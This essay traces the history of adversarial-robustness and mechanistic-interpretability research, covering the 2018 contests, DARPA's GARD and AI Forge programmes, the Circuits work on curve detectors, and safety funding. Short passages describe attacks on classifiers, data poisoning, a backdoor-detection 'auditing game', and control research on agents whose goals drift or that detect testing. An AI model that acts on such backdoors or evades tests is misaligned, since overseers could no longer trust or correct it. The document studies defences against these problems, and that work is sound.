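Another contest, AIcrowd's *Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018), did run that year. Attackers had to find the smallest change that would fool a classifier, so a computer could score every entry. Zhang took part in that one too, and co-wrote the report on it, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, with Brendel, Rauber and colleagues. The contest also had a fixed timetable and a place at a major conference, so its easier scoring may not be the main reason it finished.

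### A research problem or a threat

During the warm-up, Olsson gave a short talk on why anyone should care about adversarial examples, then turned it into a post, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). Adversarial examples are an unsolved research problem because nobody knows how to build a classifier that stays reliable on every input a person finds easy. They are also a real-world threat only if a particular attacker has something to gain and would choose this method over a simpler one. Olsson thought that machine learning experts usually knew the difference but that journalists and policy people often missed it. Carlini made the same distinction years later in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, saying that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole but that the error points to something fundamental.

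The distinction allows a defence of small-perturbation research that Gilmer and colleagues had not ruled out, since they objected mainly to its claims about security. It doesn't settle whether small perturbations were a good research problem, and Olsson didn't say which approaches were dead ends. One reader suspected that researchers already thought of their work as basic research but described it as protection against attackers because they believed reviewers expected that.

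Olsson also pointed out that the "adversary" does not have to be a person. A company that tests thousands of inputs and keeps the ones that get the most clicks is searching for a model's mistakes, whether or not it means to.

John Maxwell, writing on LessWrong, was more sceptical. He credited adversarial examples with getting more machine learning researchers to pay attention to alignment, which would count toward the recruitment test, but he gave no evidence for it. He thought them overrated as a research topic. Suppose your model is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has a model that is right 99.9% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. When the two disagree, yours is wrong about ten times out of eleven, so the attacker only has to look for disagreements. Any model that makes errors is vulnerable to this attack, and Maxwell concluded that solving adversarial examples amounts to getting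 everything right.

This argument relies on a broad definition that counts any error an attacker can find, however far the input is from a normal one. A commenter objected that a close-up of the sun labelled "cat" is just an error. The argument is also weaker against the bird-or-bicycle contest, where a model could abstain when unsure, so it didn't have to be right about everything.

Maxwell also objected to a popular analogy with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. He argued that in the cases that worry alignment researchers, the AI picks its own action to maximise something, rather than an enemy picking the input. Olsson's remark about clicks is a fair reply here, because a system that searches thousands of options for the highest score will tend to find those where the score is wrong. Maxwell granted that both kinds of search push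 a model away from the data it handles well.

He proposed to measure that problem directly. A program receives some examples of a function *f*, which stands in for what its operators want, and must choose from a set of options *F*. Its score is its regret, the gap between the best available option and the one it chose, written x̂:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{x \in F} f(x) - f(\hat{x})$$

Most options have negative values, just as most actions of a powerful system would be bad for people. The program can also abstain, which has a value of 0. If the best option is worth 10, a program that picks one worth 8 has a regret of 2. Its regret is 10 if it abstains and 60 if it picks an option worth −50. Organisers could make the test harder by adding errors to the examples or by offering only options unlike any the program has seen. Maxwell wanted the chance of choosing a negative option to fall well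 below 0.1%.

The test resembles alignment more closely than altered photographs do, and a computer could score it. But someone has to supply functions that are secret, so that entrants can't tailor their programs to them, and realistic enough for a good score to be meaningful. A commenter added that a program that learns to choose well would have to train a new model for every practice problem, so the work would always lag behind the best systems. Maxwell's test does not appear to have become a standard benchmark.

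### Why the old limit survived

The critics worked in the field, and one of them had helped create the measure they criticised. Several of the best-known robustness researchers then offered an alternative. Yet RobustBench, which launched a month after the last change to the contest's code, still centred on the old limit. Carlini (2021) was still urging colleagues to work on real systems, such as content filters and malware detectors, with realistic attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, found that some researchers had studied unrestricted attacks but that the vast majority of research kept the norm limit.

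Part of the reason is probably that researchers would have had little to show for a few months' work. The contest lacked RobustBench's quick feedback, since every attack needed human judges and the main result took 90 days. A defence that made one mistake in a million images lost, just like one that made thousands, though the organisers said they might give smaller prizes for shorter survival. Researchers also couldn't easily reuse their methods for proving a network robust, because a proof needs a mathematical description of the permitted images and nobody can write one that captures the judgement of a human panel. Gilmer and colleagues had themselves cited the large number of Lp papers as evidence of how much quantifiable rules help follow-up research.

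There was also a scientific case for continuing to work on small perturbations. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to them as necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness in general, and the field had not achieved even that. This argument is weakened by evidence from 2018 that progress on small perturbations did not transfer to other attacks.

Papers on unrestricted attackers could get published. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) interviewed the leader of one such project, which worked with language models at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. NeurIPS accepted the project's paper, although an adviser to the follow-up work thought the reviewers had mostly liked that people, rather than a formula, decided what counted as a failure. Redwood then tried simpler settings with unrestricted attackers for several months, made less progress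 than it wanted, and stopped. Its researchers already cared about catastrophic risk and depended less than most on conference papers, so the difficulty of the problem must explain some of the field's reluctance.

A better threat model was therefore probably not enough to redirect the field without some way to measure partial progress, though a contest that never opened is weak evidence of what a funded one could have done. When researchers turned to language models, they almost always dropped the limit and let the attacker write anything, since a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues see this as a drawback because defences are harder to compare without a limit.

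## GARD and the military and industry funding of robustness

In February 2019, five months after the organisers announced the bird-or-bicycle contest, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a four-year programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA funds early-stage research for the US military, and it set up GARD to test defences against realistic attackers. The programme had a much richer sponsor than the contest, as well as a budget, a timetable and an official evaluator, none of which the contest ever secured.

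### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, describes an arms race that the attackers were winning. Attacks needed less and less knowledge of the model, while most defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA thought adversarial training was more promising, but it was slow and didn't protect against changes outside the distance measure used in training. DARPA also complained, as Gilmer and colleagues had the year before, that researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that had little to do with security.

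DARPA divided the work into three parts:

- Theory: find out what makes a model vulnerable, and how much protection a defender can get for a given cost.
- Defences: build methods that work against broad classes of attack. DARPA called this the heart of the programme.
- Evaluation: build a shared testbed and keep it stocked with the latest published attacks.

A group that won a contract for theory or defences could not also build the testbed, and a separate government evaluator designed the tests. Every defence team had to protect systems that process still images, as well as sound, video or both. The attacker might know everything about the model, only be able to query it, or know almost nothing. Teams could also choose to defend against *poisoning*, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world, where an attacker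 might, for example, put stickers on a street sign.

DARPA scored defences with two ratios. Let N be a model's accuracy with no attack and no defence, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. Then:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. DIBD, the "defense improvement over baseline defense", compares that recovery with what the existing defence achieves. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 30%, and a new one to 50%. The DFOM is 40/80, or 0.5, and the DIBD is 40/20, or 2. The goals rose steeply:

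| Phase | Length | Sensors | Image goal (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video goal (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | Several, such as two cameras | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds together, such as camera and microphone | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

The final goals were very ambitious. If an attack reduces an undefended model's accuracy from 95% to zero, a DFOM of 0.95 requires just over 90% accuracy under attack. The best score in 2024 on RobustBench's L-infinity list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, was 73.71%, and DARPA wanted results on datasets as large as ImageNet. DARPA's optimism was not unusual, since Carlini had been about as hopeful in 2020.

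A new defence can hardly do better than restore all the lost accuracy, so its DIBD can exceed 100 only if the existing defence restores less than 1% of that accuracy. Teams could therefore reach the last DIBD goal for sound and video only where existing defences were almost useless. DARPA may have expected existing defences to be this weak, since it knew of no published defences against physical attacks on audio.

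DARPA also knew that a weak attack makes a defence look good, and warned that one of its minor measures could be gamed that way. Yet it barred teams from inventing attacks to advance their research and relied on published ones, which the testbed's builders would adapt. A skilled evaluator could still have built adaptive attacks from published techniques, as Tramèr and colleagues did a year later, but only by working on one defence at a time.

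### A human deceiver

DARPA presented GARD as safety work. Its announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), called the problem an "acute safety challenge", and Hava Siegelmann, who designed the programme, wanted machine learning to be "safe and incapable of being deceived". The announcement gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Gilmer and colleagues had already responded to that example with a photograph of a fallen stop sign.

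In GARD, deception means a human opponent tampering with what a model sees, hears or learns from, whereas alignment researchers usually use the word for a model that misleads the people in charge of it. The technical part of the solicitation does not mention AI escaping human control or becoming more capable than people. DARPA excluded "AI strategy" and "agent models" from the programme's scope, unless a method from those areas helped with the programme's specific problems. The budget documents do refer to control, but in the context of fears that adversaries will "take control of autonomous systems", according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

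Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher who took over GARD shortly before work began, drew the same boundary in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode from the year before the programme ended. When the host asked whether GARD was also looking at the damage AI could do to the world, Draper replied that how people should use a system that works correctly was a question for regulators and policy experts, and that GARD dealt with systems an adversary could break. That boundary excludes a model that works correctly but helps someone build a weapon, as well as one that pursues the wrong goal without outside interference.

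Draper's nightmare was a society that depended on AI its enemies could break, for instance by making self-driving cars crash all over a city. Such an attack could count as a catastrophic risk if it killed enough people. GARD's researchers therefore had a reason to think about disasters, but only those an enemy causes by fooling a model.

### The teams and their tools

GARD had about 15 partners, according to Draper, and universities did most of the work. Intel announced in April 2020 that it would lead a "multimillion-dollar" team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The team's first task was to make object detection harder to fool by checking whether what a camera sees is consistent across the picture and over time. Tom Goldstein and five other computer scientists received $3.1 million for four years, according to the University of Maryland's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to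 Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. They planned to study systems such as copyright filters and stock-market bots, whose security nobody had examined as far as Goldstein knew. They also wanted to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed.

DARPA did not fix the size of awards in advance. If Maryland's award was typical, 15 partners would have cost about $46 million over four years, or nearly $12 million a year. That is a rough guess from a single award, but it is close to the $10 million that the Pentagon requested for GARD in fiscal 2024, as DefenseScoop reported.

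In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released a set of free tools from the programme. Two Six Technologies was the main developer of Armory, a testbed that lets an evaluator run a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and that IBM continued to develop with DARPA's support. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in a real scene to confuse an object detector. The research organisation MITRE supplied datasets, and Google Research supplied "test dummies", which are defences with known flaws that newcomers can practise breaking to learn to look for the weaknesses of one particular defence.

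By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of these tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. DefenseScoop reported that Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, explained the danger at an online event hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. He gave the example of a sticker that might make a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

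Turek called GARD's defences state-of-the-art. DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, lists the tools but gives no scores against the 2019 goals. The theory was also incomplete. Draper said that cryptographers can state how much security a longer key adds, but that his field still had no equivalent.

### GARD on the three tests

GARD probably did well on recruitment, since it did not select for people already worried about AI. It offered university groups four years of funding, enough to cover much of a doctorate. DARPA expected to place no limits on publication and kept military systems and data out of the programme, so researchers with no interest in weapons could join. But nobody has published a count of the students it funded, and some of the money went to researchers already working on robustness. Goldstein and his colleague John Dickerson, for example, planned to build on their own earlier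 research.

GARD directed researchers' attention better than RobustBench in one respect, because its teams had to consider a particular attacker with limited knowledge, time and computing power in a physical setting. That is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. But GARD did not lead the researchers to focus any more on the dangers of highly capable AI, which DARPA had left out of the problem.

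The public record is clearer about where GARD's tools went than about where its people went. The tools went to the Pentagon and to an open-source community that DARPA hoped would continue without its support. Draper planned to return to academia, since DARPA programme managers can serve at most five years.

GARD also provides some evidence that money might not have kept the 2018 contest going. The program funded work on more realistic attackers and ran to completion, but RobustBench still launched with the old perturbation limit ten months after GARD's planned start. Researchers outside GARD had no contractual obligation to use its scenarios.

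### Does the funder explain the difference?

The two fields might have diverged because researchers took up the concerns of their funders. On this account, robustness researchers studied enemies because defence agencies funded them, while interpretability researchers thought about catastrophe, the main worry of the safety philanthropists who paid for their work.

DARPA funded research on explanation before it funded GARD. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, supported systems that could explain their conclusions in terms that military users would understand and trust. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), part of its budget request, puts the programme's cost at $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, with $26.1 million requested for 2020. Each figure exceeds the 2024 request for GARD, though that was GARD's final year. Open Philanthropy,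 a philanthropic funder, also made grants for both robustness and interpretability in 2021.

The Explainable AI programme had a different purpose from mechanistic interpretability. An explanation succeeded if it helped a user decide whether to rely on the system, and the budget description doesn't require it to trace the computation inside a network. Like GARD's solicitation, that description contains nothing about AI escaping human control. So in the late 2010s DARPA gave both robustness and explanation researchers practical military problems, neither of which concerned catastrophic risk. This supports a narrower version of the claim, that what a funder asks for affects what researchers work on, even if the type of funder doesn't determine it.

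DARPA has since changed what it asks for. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme covering interpretability, control and adversarial robustness together. DARPA launched it with the National Science Foundation in June 2026 as AI Forge. The roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out five research challenges in each of the three areas. It draws on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

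Many of these challenges would be familiar to an alignment researcher. DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision, which is close to the definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under the heading of control, it asks for secure enclosures for AI agents, on the assumption that an agent's learned goals may differ from what its operators intended. It also wants tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and groundwork for keeping human control over more capable systems.

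The robustness challenges have also moved beyond altered images to poisoned training data, groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, and attackers that are themselves AI systems. But the adversary is still an outsider. DARPA put a model's own deception and drifting goals in a separate area, control, so a researcher who joins the programme through its robustness challenges could again spend years on attackers without studying misalignment. Because the same funder assigns the two fields different dangers in the same document, the subject of robustness must account for part of the difference, although the government also chose to divide the programme into three areas.

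It is too early to judge whom AI Forge will recruit. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first call to universities. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Awards last 12 months and are capped at $1.5 million in the first round, so they offer a new doctoral student less security than GARD's did. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. By November the programme had added a fourth area, assurance, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* included a challenge on controlling AI that does research on its own.

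Some people in the safety community welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, shared DARPA's call in the hope that alignment research would reach government and military systems. Such recruitment could bring people who already worry about AI into defence work.

DARPA still runs narrower programmes. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a team that will attack the AI in military ground vehicles and drones to find its weaknesses. GARD had excluded attacks on military systems.

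Companies and investors now fund interpretability too. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million from investors including the AI company Anthropic. The company Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. Investors need products that customers will buy, and most customers probably want to fix errors in the models they already use. Commercial funding could therefore steer interpretability researchers toward everyday reliability, much as GARD kept robustness researchers focused on human opponents.

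## The Circuits articles and the journal Distill

Five years before Goodfire raised its $50 million, a small group at OpenAI called the Clarity team did much of the work in mechanistic interpretability. Its leader, Chris Olah, had worked at Google Brain and co-written an early paper on AI safety. He thought machine learning rewarded the wrong kind of research and hoped to draw people into a different kind.

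### Olah's plan for the field

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post he wrote after long discussions with Olah. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The post gives Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment.

In Olah's view, machine learning researchers mainly chased record benchmark scores by trial and error, without finding out what their models were doing. Career incentives encouraged this, because universities hired and promoted people for conference papers, and reviewers judged those papers by whether they beat the best existing score or, less often, proved a theorem.

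Olah wanted researchers to improve models by understanding them, and a large part of the field to catalogue what it found inside them. He also expected this work to change what people worried about. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, that person would notice when nobody had done so.

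He expected interpretability to attract researchers for several reasons. They could do it without much computing power, at a time when only a few laboratories could train the largest models. So much was left to discover that impressive results should come fairly easily for a few years. The work also had the traditional virtues of science, which motivate many people.

Olah also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study connections and pathways in brains and cells. He thought they would bring high standards of evidence and skill at spotting recurring patterns. In return, they would get funding, plenty of publishable results and much easier experiments, because a researcher can read and change every weight in an artificial network.

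A neuroscientist could accept this offer without any opinion about AI risk, but Olah's own reasons included safety. Above all, he hoped developers could inspect a model before releasing it and discard it if it had learned something dangerous. He also hoped they could train models to reach decisions for the right reasons, or learn from a model's internal knowledge without letting it act in the world. He accepted that better understanding would probably also speed up AI progress, but bet that the benefits would outweigh this.

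### A journal for work without a score

Researchers who took up this work still needed publications that hiring committees would count. Olah had founded the online journal Distill partly to meet this need. Distill sent articles to peer reviewers and registered them with the usual academic indexes. Its reviewers judged whether an article advanced the field's discussion, explained its subject exceptionally well and was open about its weaknesses, and they did not require a record benchmark score. Authors often spent more than 100 hours writing and illustrating one article, usually with interactive diagrams.

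The Circuits articles appeared in Distill as a "thread", a collection of short papers that anyone could propose to join. A *circuit* is a small group of connected units whose joint computation a researcher can describe. *Zoom In* opened the thread in March 2020, and eight more articles followed. The thread's introduction described its content as early exploratory research and invited newcomers to ask for small projects in an open chat channel. When Olah gave the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* at a 2020 conference, the channel had more than 300 members, though only about 20 were active. Membership passed 600 by January 2021.

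In July 2021 the editors suspended the journal for a year, and the break later became indefinite. In their announcement, Distill (2021), they said they no longer believed a journal could win credit for this kind of work, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones ignored them even in Distill. The editors also concluded that authors lacked time and design skills rather than places to publish.

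Distill's editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. On some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping authors whose work they might then have to reject. They also wrote many of the articles themselves, because few other people were interested. Critics saw this as self-promotion, so the editors held back several of their own pieces that they thought readers would value. They expected that most authors would do better publishing on their own websites.

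Daniel Filan, the interviewer in the Redwood case, had reviewed Hubinger's post before the journal closed. He thought Distill was a step in the right direction, but that ambitious researchers could still get more reward for less effort elsewhere. The editors' experience supports him. Yet conference papers on mechanistic interpretability multiplied after 2023, so the field evidently grew without the journal Olah had founded to support it.

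### Ten curve detectors

The most detailed work in the thread is about ten curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, including unit 3b:379. The network has about 10,000 units, and researchers disagreed about whether any beyond the simplest edge detectors had a meaning that a person could state. The team chose curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw, and because their detectors appear early enough in the network for someone to trace every connection back to the image.

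*Curve Detectors* makes four claims about these units:

- They respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that often appears alongside curves.
- They respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- They have no important second function.
- Together they cover every orientation.

For the first claim, the team relied on *feature visualization*, which generates images to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the response, so the image is evidence of what causes the unit to respond. The images still showed curves when the team rewarded the method for producing varied results. But *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) found that networks process such images very differently from natural ones, so this evidence is weaker than it first looked.

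Photographs showed the unit's ordinary behaviour more directly. Unit 3b:379 responds in only 11% of cases, and strongly in far fewer. The photographs that produce the strongest responses contain clear curves at the right angle. Curves that are too flat or slightly rotated produce weaker responses, and curves more than 45 degrees off suppress the unit most.

Many of the strongest photographs also showed clocks, so the unit might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, the team used the fact that a unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before:

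$$z = \sum_i w_i a_i + b, \qquad \text{response} = \max(0, z)$$

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the response of an earlier unit, w<sub>i</sub> is the weight on its connection, and b is a constant. Each earlier unit contributes w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>, and the team could make a picture of the largest contributions. These pictures showed curves, including faint ones that Cammarata had missed when he sorted photographs by hand. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer trust his eyes on subtle cases.

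However, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total response when the team weighted each level of response by its strength and frequency. The rest came from images that Cammarata had put in other groups, which the team blamed on labelling errors and noisy images. The faint curves support that explanation, but anyone who accepted it without checking each image could miss a real second function.

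The team tested the units more precisely with drawings, and some drawn curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average. The units also responded a little to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape at the right angle. To check, the team drew corners and rounded them off step by step, and the response grew as the corners became more like curves.

To test the last claim, the team rotated photographs and watched one unit's response fade as its neighbour's grew. Together, the units covered every orientation except for two wide gaps, which other units partly filled. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later found detectors missing from the original family that help to fill those gaps. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that looks for meaningful combinations of units instead of single ones.

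### Reading the weights and rebuilding them

All this evidence concerns what the units respond to, but the team also wanted to know how the network computes the response. Olah and colleagues explained in *Zoom In* that an earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors, and that a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each later curve detector. Each weight corresponds to one position in the image. A curve that the earlier unit detects at that position increases the later unit's response if the weight is positive and decreases it if the weight is negative.

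When the two units are tuned to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later unit detects short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. When the two are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. A detector for curves at another angle has nearly the same weights, rotated, so someone who understands one detector in the family understands most of the others.

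The team simplified a little to get these grids by multiplying two steps of the calculation together and ignoring an operation between them. They also did not understand the role of many small weights.

To test their interpretation, the team tried to build curve detectors themselves. Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, from the first simple filters to the curve detectors. The team set these weights from their understanding of the algorithm rather than copying the trained ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-built and trained detectors responded similarly to the same drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations.

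This is the best evidence in the case study, because an explanation that left out an essential step would probably have produced units that didn't work. But drawings of curves can't show whether the original units also respond to something else. Putting the hand-built units into the real network is a better check, because the network's accuracy should fall if they lack a function it relies on. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports in *200 COP in MI* that the team did this for a circuit of about 50,000 weights and mostly recovered the original performance. He lists as open problems how much more a better version could recover and whether someone could add colour.

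### What this taught that a leaderboard does not

RobustBench gives newcomers a question and a test, so they can work on a better answer, but someone who joined the Circuits project had to decide what to claim about a network and what evidence would count against it. In his talk, Olah asked how anyone could know that unit 4b:409, which responds to photographs of dogs' heads, wasn't detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggested that the unit was detecting the whole head.

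A newcomer could also find something nobody had been looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The units were unexpected but make sense in hindsight, because a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this pattern along its edge. A leaderboard entry can reveal a surprising weakness in a model, but discovering a new kind of object to study does not improve the entry's rank.

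These skills are useful for alignment research, where people often have to work without an agreed measure of success. The drawback was slow and uncertain feedback. The team planned to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Students could get a score for a new image defence by running AutoAttack, but they needed an experienced person to judge whether the evidence for a new explanation was good enough. Distill's editors considered such mentoring the largest part of their work behind the scenes. This need for experienced judgement may be one reason mentors had more influence on newcomers to interpretability than on newcomers to robustness, though no one has measured that influence.

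### The danger of well-chosen examples

The team picked the curve detectors because they were an easy case, so success with ten of them is weak evidence about the other units in the network. *Zoom In* itself describes a unit that detects cars, and in the next layer the network spreads that information over several units that mostly detect dogs. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them applies to 25 pairs of meanings, and nobody can read it the way the team read the curve weights.

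There is also no score that falls when an explanation is wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how convincing a wrong explanation can be. From each of several collections of text, they took the ten sentences that made a neuron in BERT, a Google language model, respond most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates. In those from a collection of novels, characters pulled documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear, consistent explanation that was probably wrong.

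To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random picks. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. But when Bolukbasi and colleagues used random mixtures of neurons instead of single neurons, both people found a pattern in 82% of the sets, so a meaningful-looking pattern is poor evidence that a particular neuron stands for anything. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

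This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar internal representations. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and so resemble one another. Each dataset also covers only a narrow part of English, so its furthest sentences come from a different region than those of other datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test every explanation on several datasets.

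The work on curve detectors withstands this criticism fairly well, because the team had drawings, weights and a working replacement as well as photographs. Their quicker work is more open to it. Olah said in his talk that the team understood about 3,000 InceptionV1 units quite well, and they can't have spent months on each family. At three months for every ten units, one person would need 250 years to get through the network. *Curve Detectors* argues in reply that a few seconds with a feature visualization and some of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly usually reveal its main function. The BERT results and the findings of Geirhos and colleagues cast doubt on those two kinds of evidence. Filan also did not expect manual inspection of every unit to work for larger models.

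### Falsifiable claims and a young science

Olah and colleagues had expected criticism that their work was too qualitative. They compared interpretability to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm, in which people don't yet agree on what to study or how to judge results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, which came later, and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, under which a claim about a network must be one that an experiment could disprove.

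Claims about circuits meet that standard because they predict what will happen if someone edits the weights. InceptionV1, for example, appears to process left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then combine them. If so, removing a unit for right-facing heads should impair the network mainly on animals that face right, and Olah reported that it did. But such claims are narrow, since knowing how a network finds dog heads leaves most of its behaviour unexplained.

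Gabriel Goh, another member of the Clarity team, proposed a demanding test in the comments on Hubinger's post. An interpretable version of a network would count as faithful if it could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. This test comes close to giving a numerical score, and the hand-built curve detectors nearly passed it for one small part of InceptionV1.

The team was also developing an "auditing game" to test whether its tools could find faults. One researcher secretly changes a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must use interpretability tools to find the change, without looking at the network's mistakes. This resembles an adaptive attack in robustness research, because someone is trying to make the method fail. Filan asked in his review how often the auditors had succeeded.

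*Zoom In* ends with a historical argument. Microscopes existed for about fifty years without becoming important to science, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen, including the first picture of a cell. His discovery was qualitative and still changed biology. This shows that a field can be valuable before it has good measurements, but it is only one example, and other young sciences went nowhere. The argument about falsifiability is stronger, provided that people other than an explanation's inventors try to prove it wrong. In robustness research, Carlini and his co-authors did this, and they had a shared set of models to attack.

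### How much the articles said about alignment

This work gave readers almost no sign that it had to do with alignment. *Zoom In* presents it as a new natural science. The article comes closest to alignment when it suggests concentrating on a few models "of particular societal importance" if different networks turn out to have little in common. Its acknowledgements thank Hubinger, Filan and other people known for safety research, but don't explain the connection. *Curve Detectors* mentions adversarial attacks, self-driving cars and medical research. The thread's introduction and Olah's conference talk don't mention alignment either.

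Readers had to look elsewhere for the safety argument. Hubinger's post appeared on the Alignment Forum, whose readers were already interested in safety. In his list of open problems, Nanda refers readers to a request for proposals that Olah wrote as part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants, saying it explains the motivation better than he could. Olah cautioned in the comments on Hubinger's post that not everyone around Distill agreed with him about safety.

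The team may have left safety out to avoid putting off the neuroscientists and mainstream researchers it hoped to recruit, or because the subject seemed out of place in a technical article about curves. Either way, the articles by themselves did little better than RobustBench on the attention test. If newcomers to circuits thought more about catastrophic risk than newcomers to robustness did, mentors, forums and funders were probably the reason.

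Nanda wanted to understand a human-level model well enough to help align it, but he seems to have wanted the field to stay open to people with other goals. He encouraged readers who considered AGI overblown to work on image circuits. The Distill results were among the main things that had convinced him that reverse-engineering a neural network was possible at all. For someone with his goals, they made interpretability look like a workable approach to alignment, even though the articles had not argued that it was.

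## Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to both fields

In October 2021 Olah published the safety argument that the Circuits articles had left out. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was inviting proposals for alignment research. That year Open Philanthropy also gave about $5.4 million to robustness researchers. Because the same safety funder funded both fields, the type of funder can't explain the differences between the two sets of grants.

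### Twelve robustness grants

The largest grant went to Aleksander Mądry at MIT. Open Philanthropy described its purpose as research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and used almost the same words for its grants to eleven other researchers that year. The table also lists four grants from other years.

| Researcher | Institution | Amount | Early-career | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
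| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | | 2021 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | Yes | 2021 |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Yes | 2021 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Yes | August 2021 |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Yes | August 2021 |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | | 2021 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | | 2021 |
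| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | | 2021 |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Yes | August 2021 |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | | 2021 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Yes | January 2021 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Yes (postdoc) | August 2021 |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | | **Outside 2021:** February 2023 |
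| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | | **Outside 2021:** later follow-up |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | | **Outside 2021:** August 2022 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | | **Outside 2021:** January 2023 |

Open Philanthropy had also given Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley $1,111,000 in December 2019 to fund students, but robustness was only one of their subjects.

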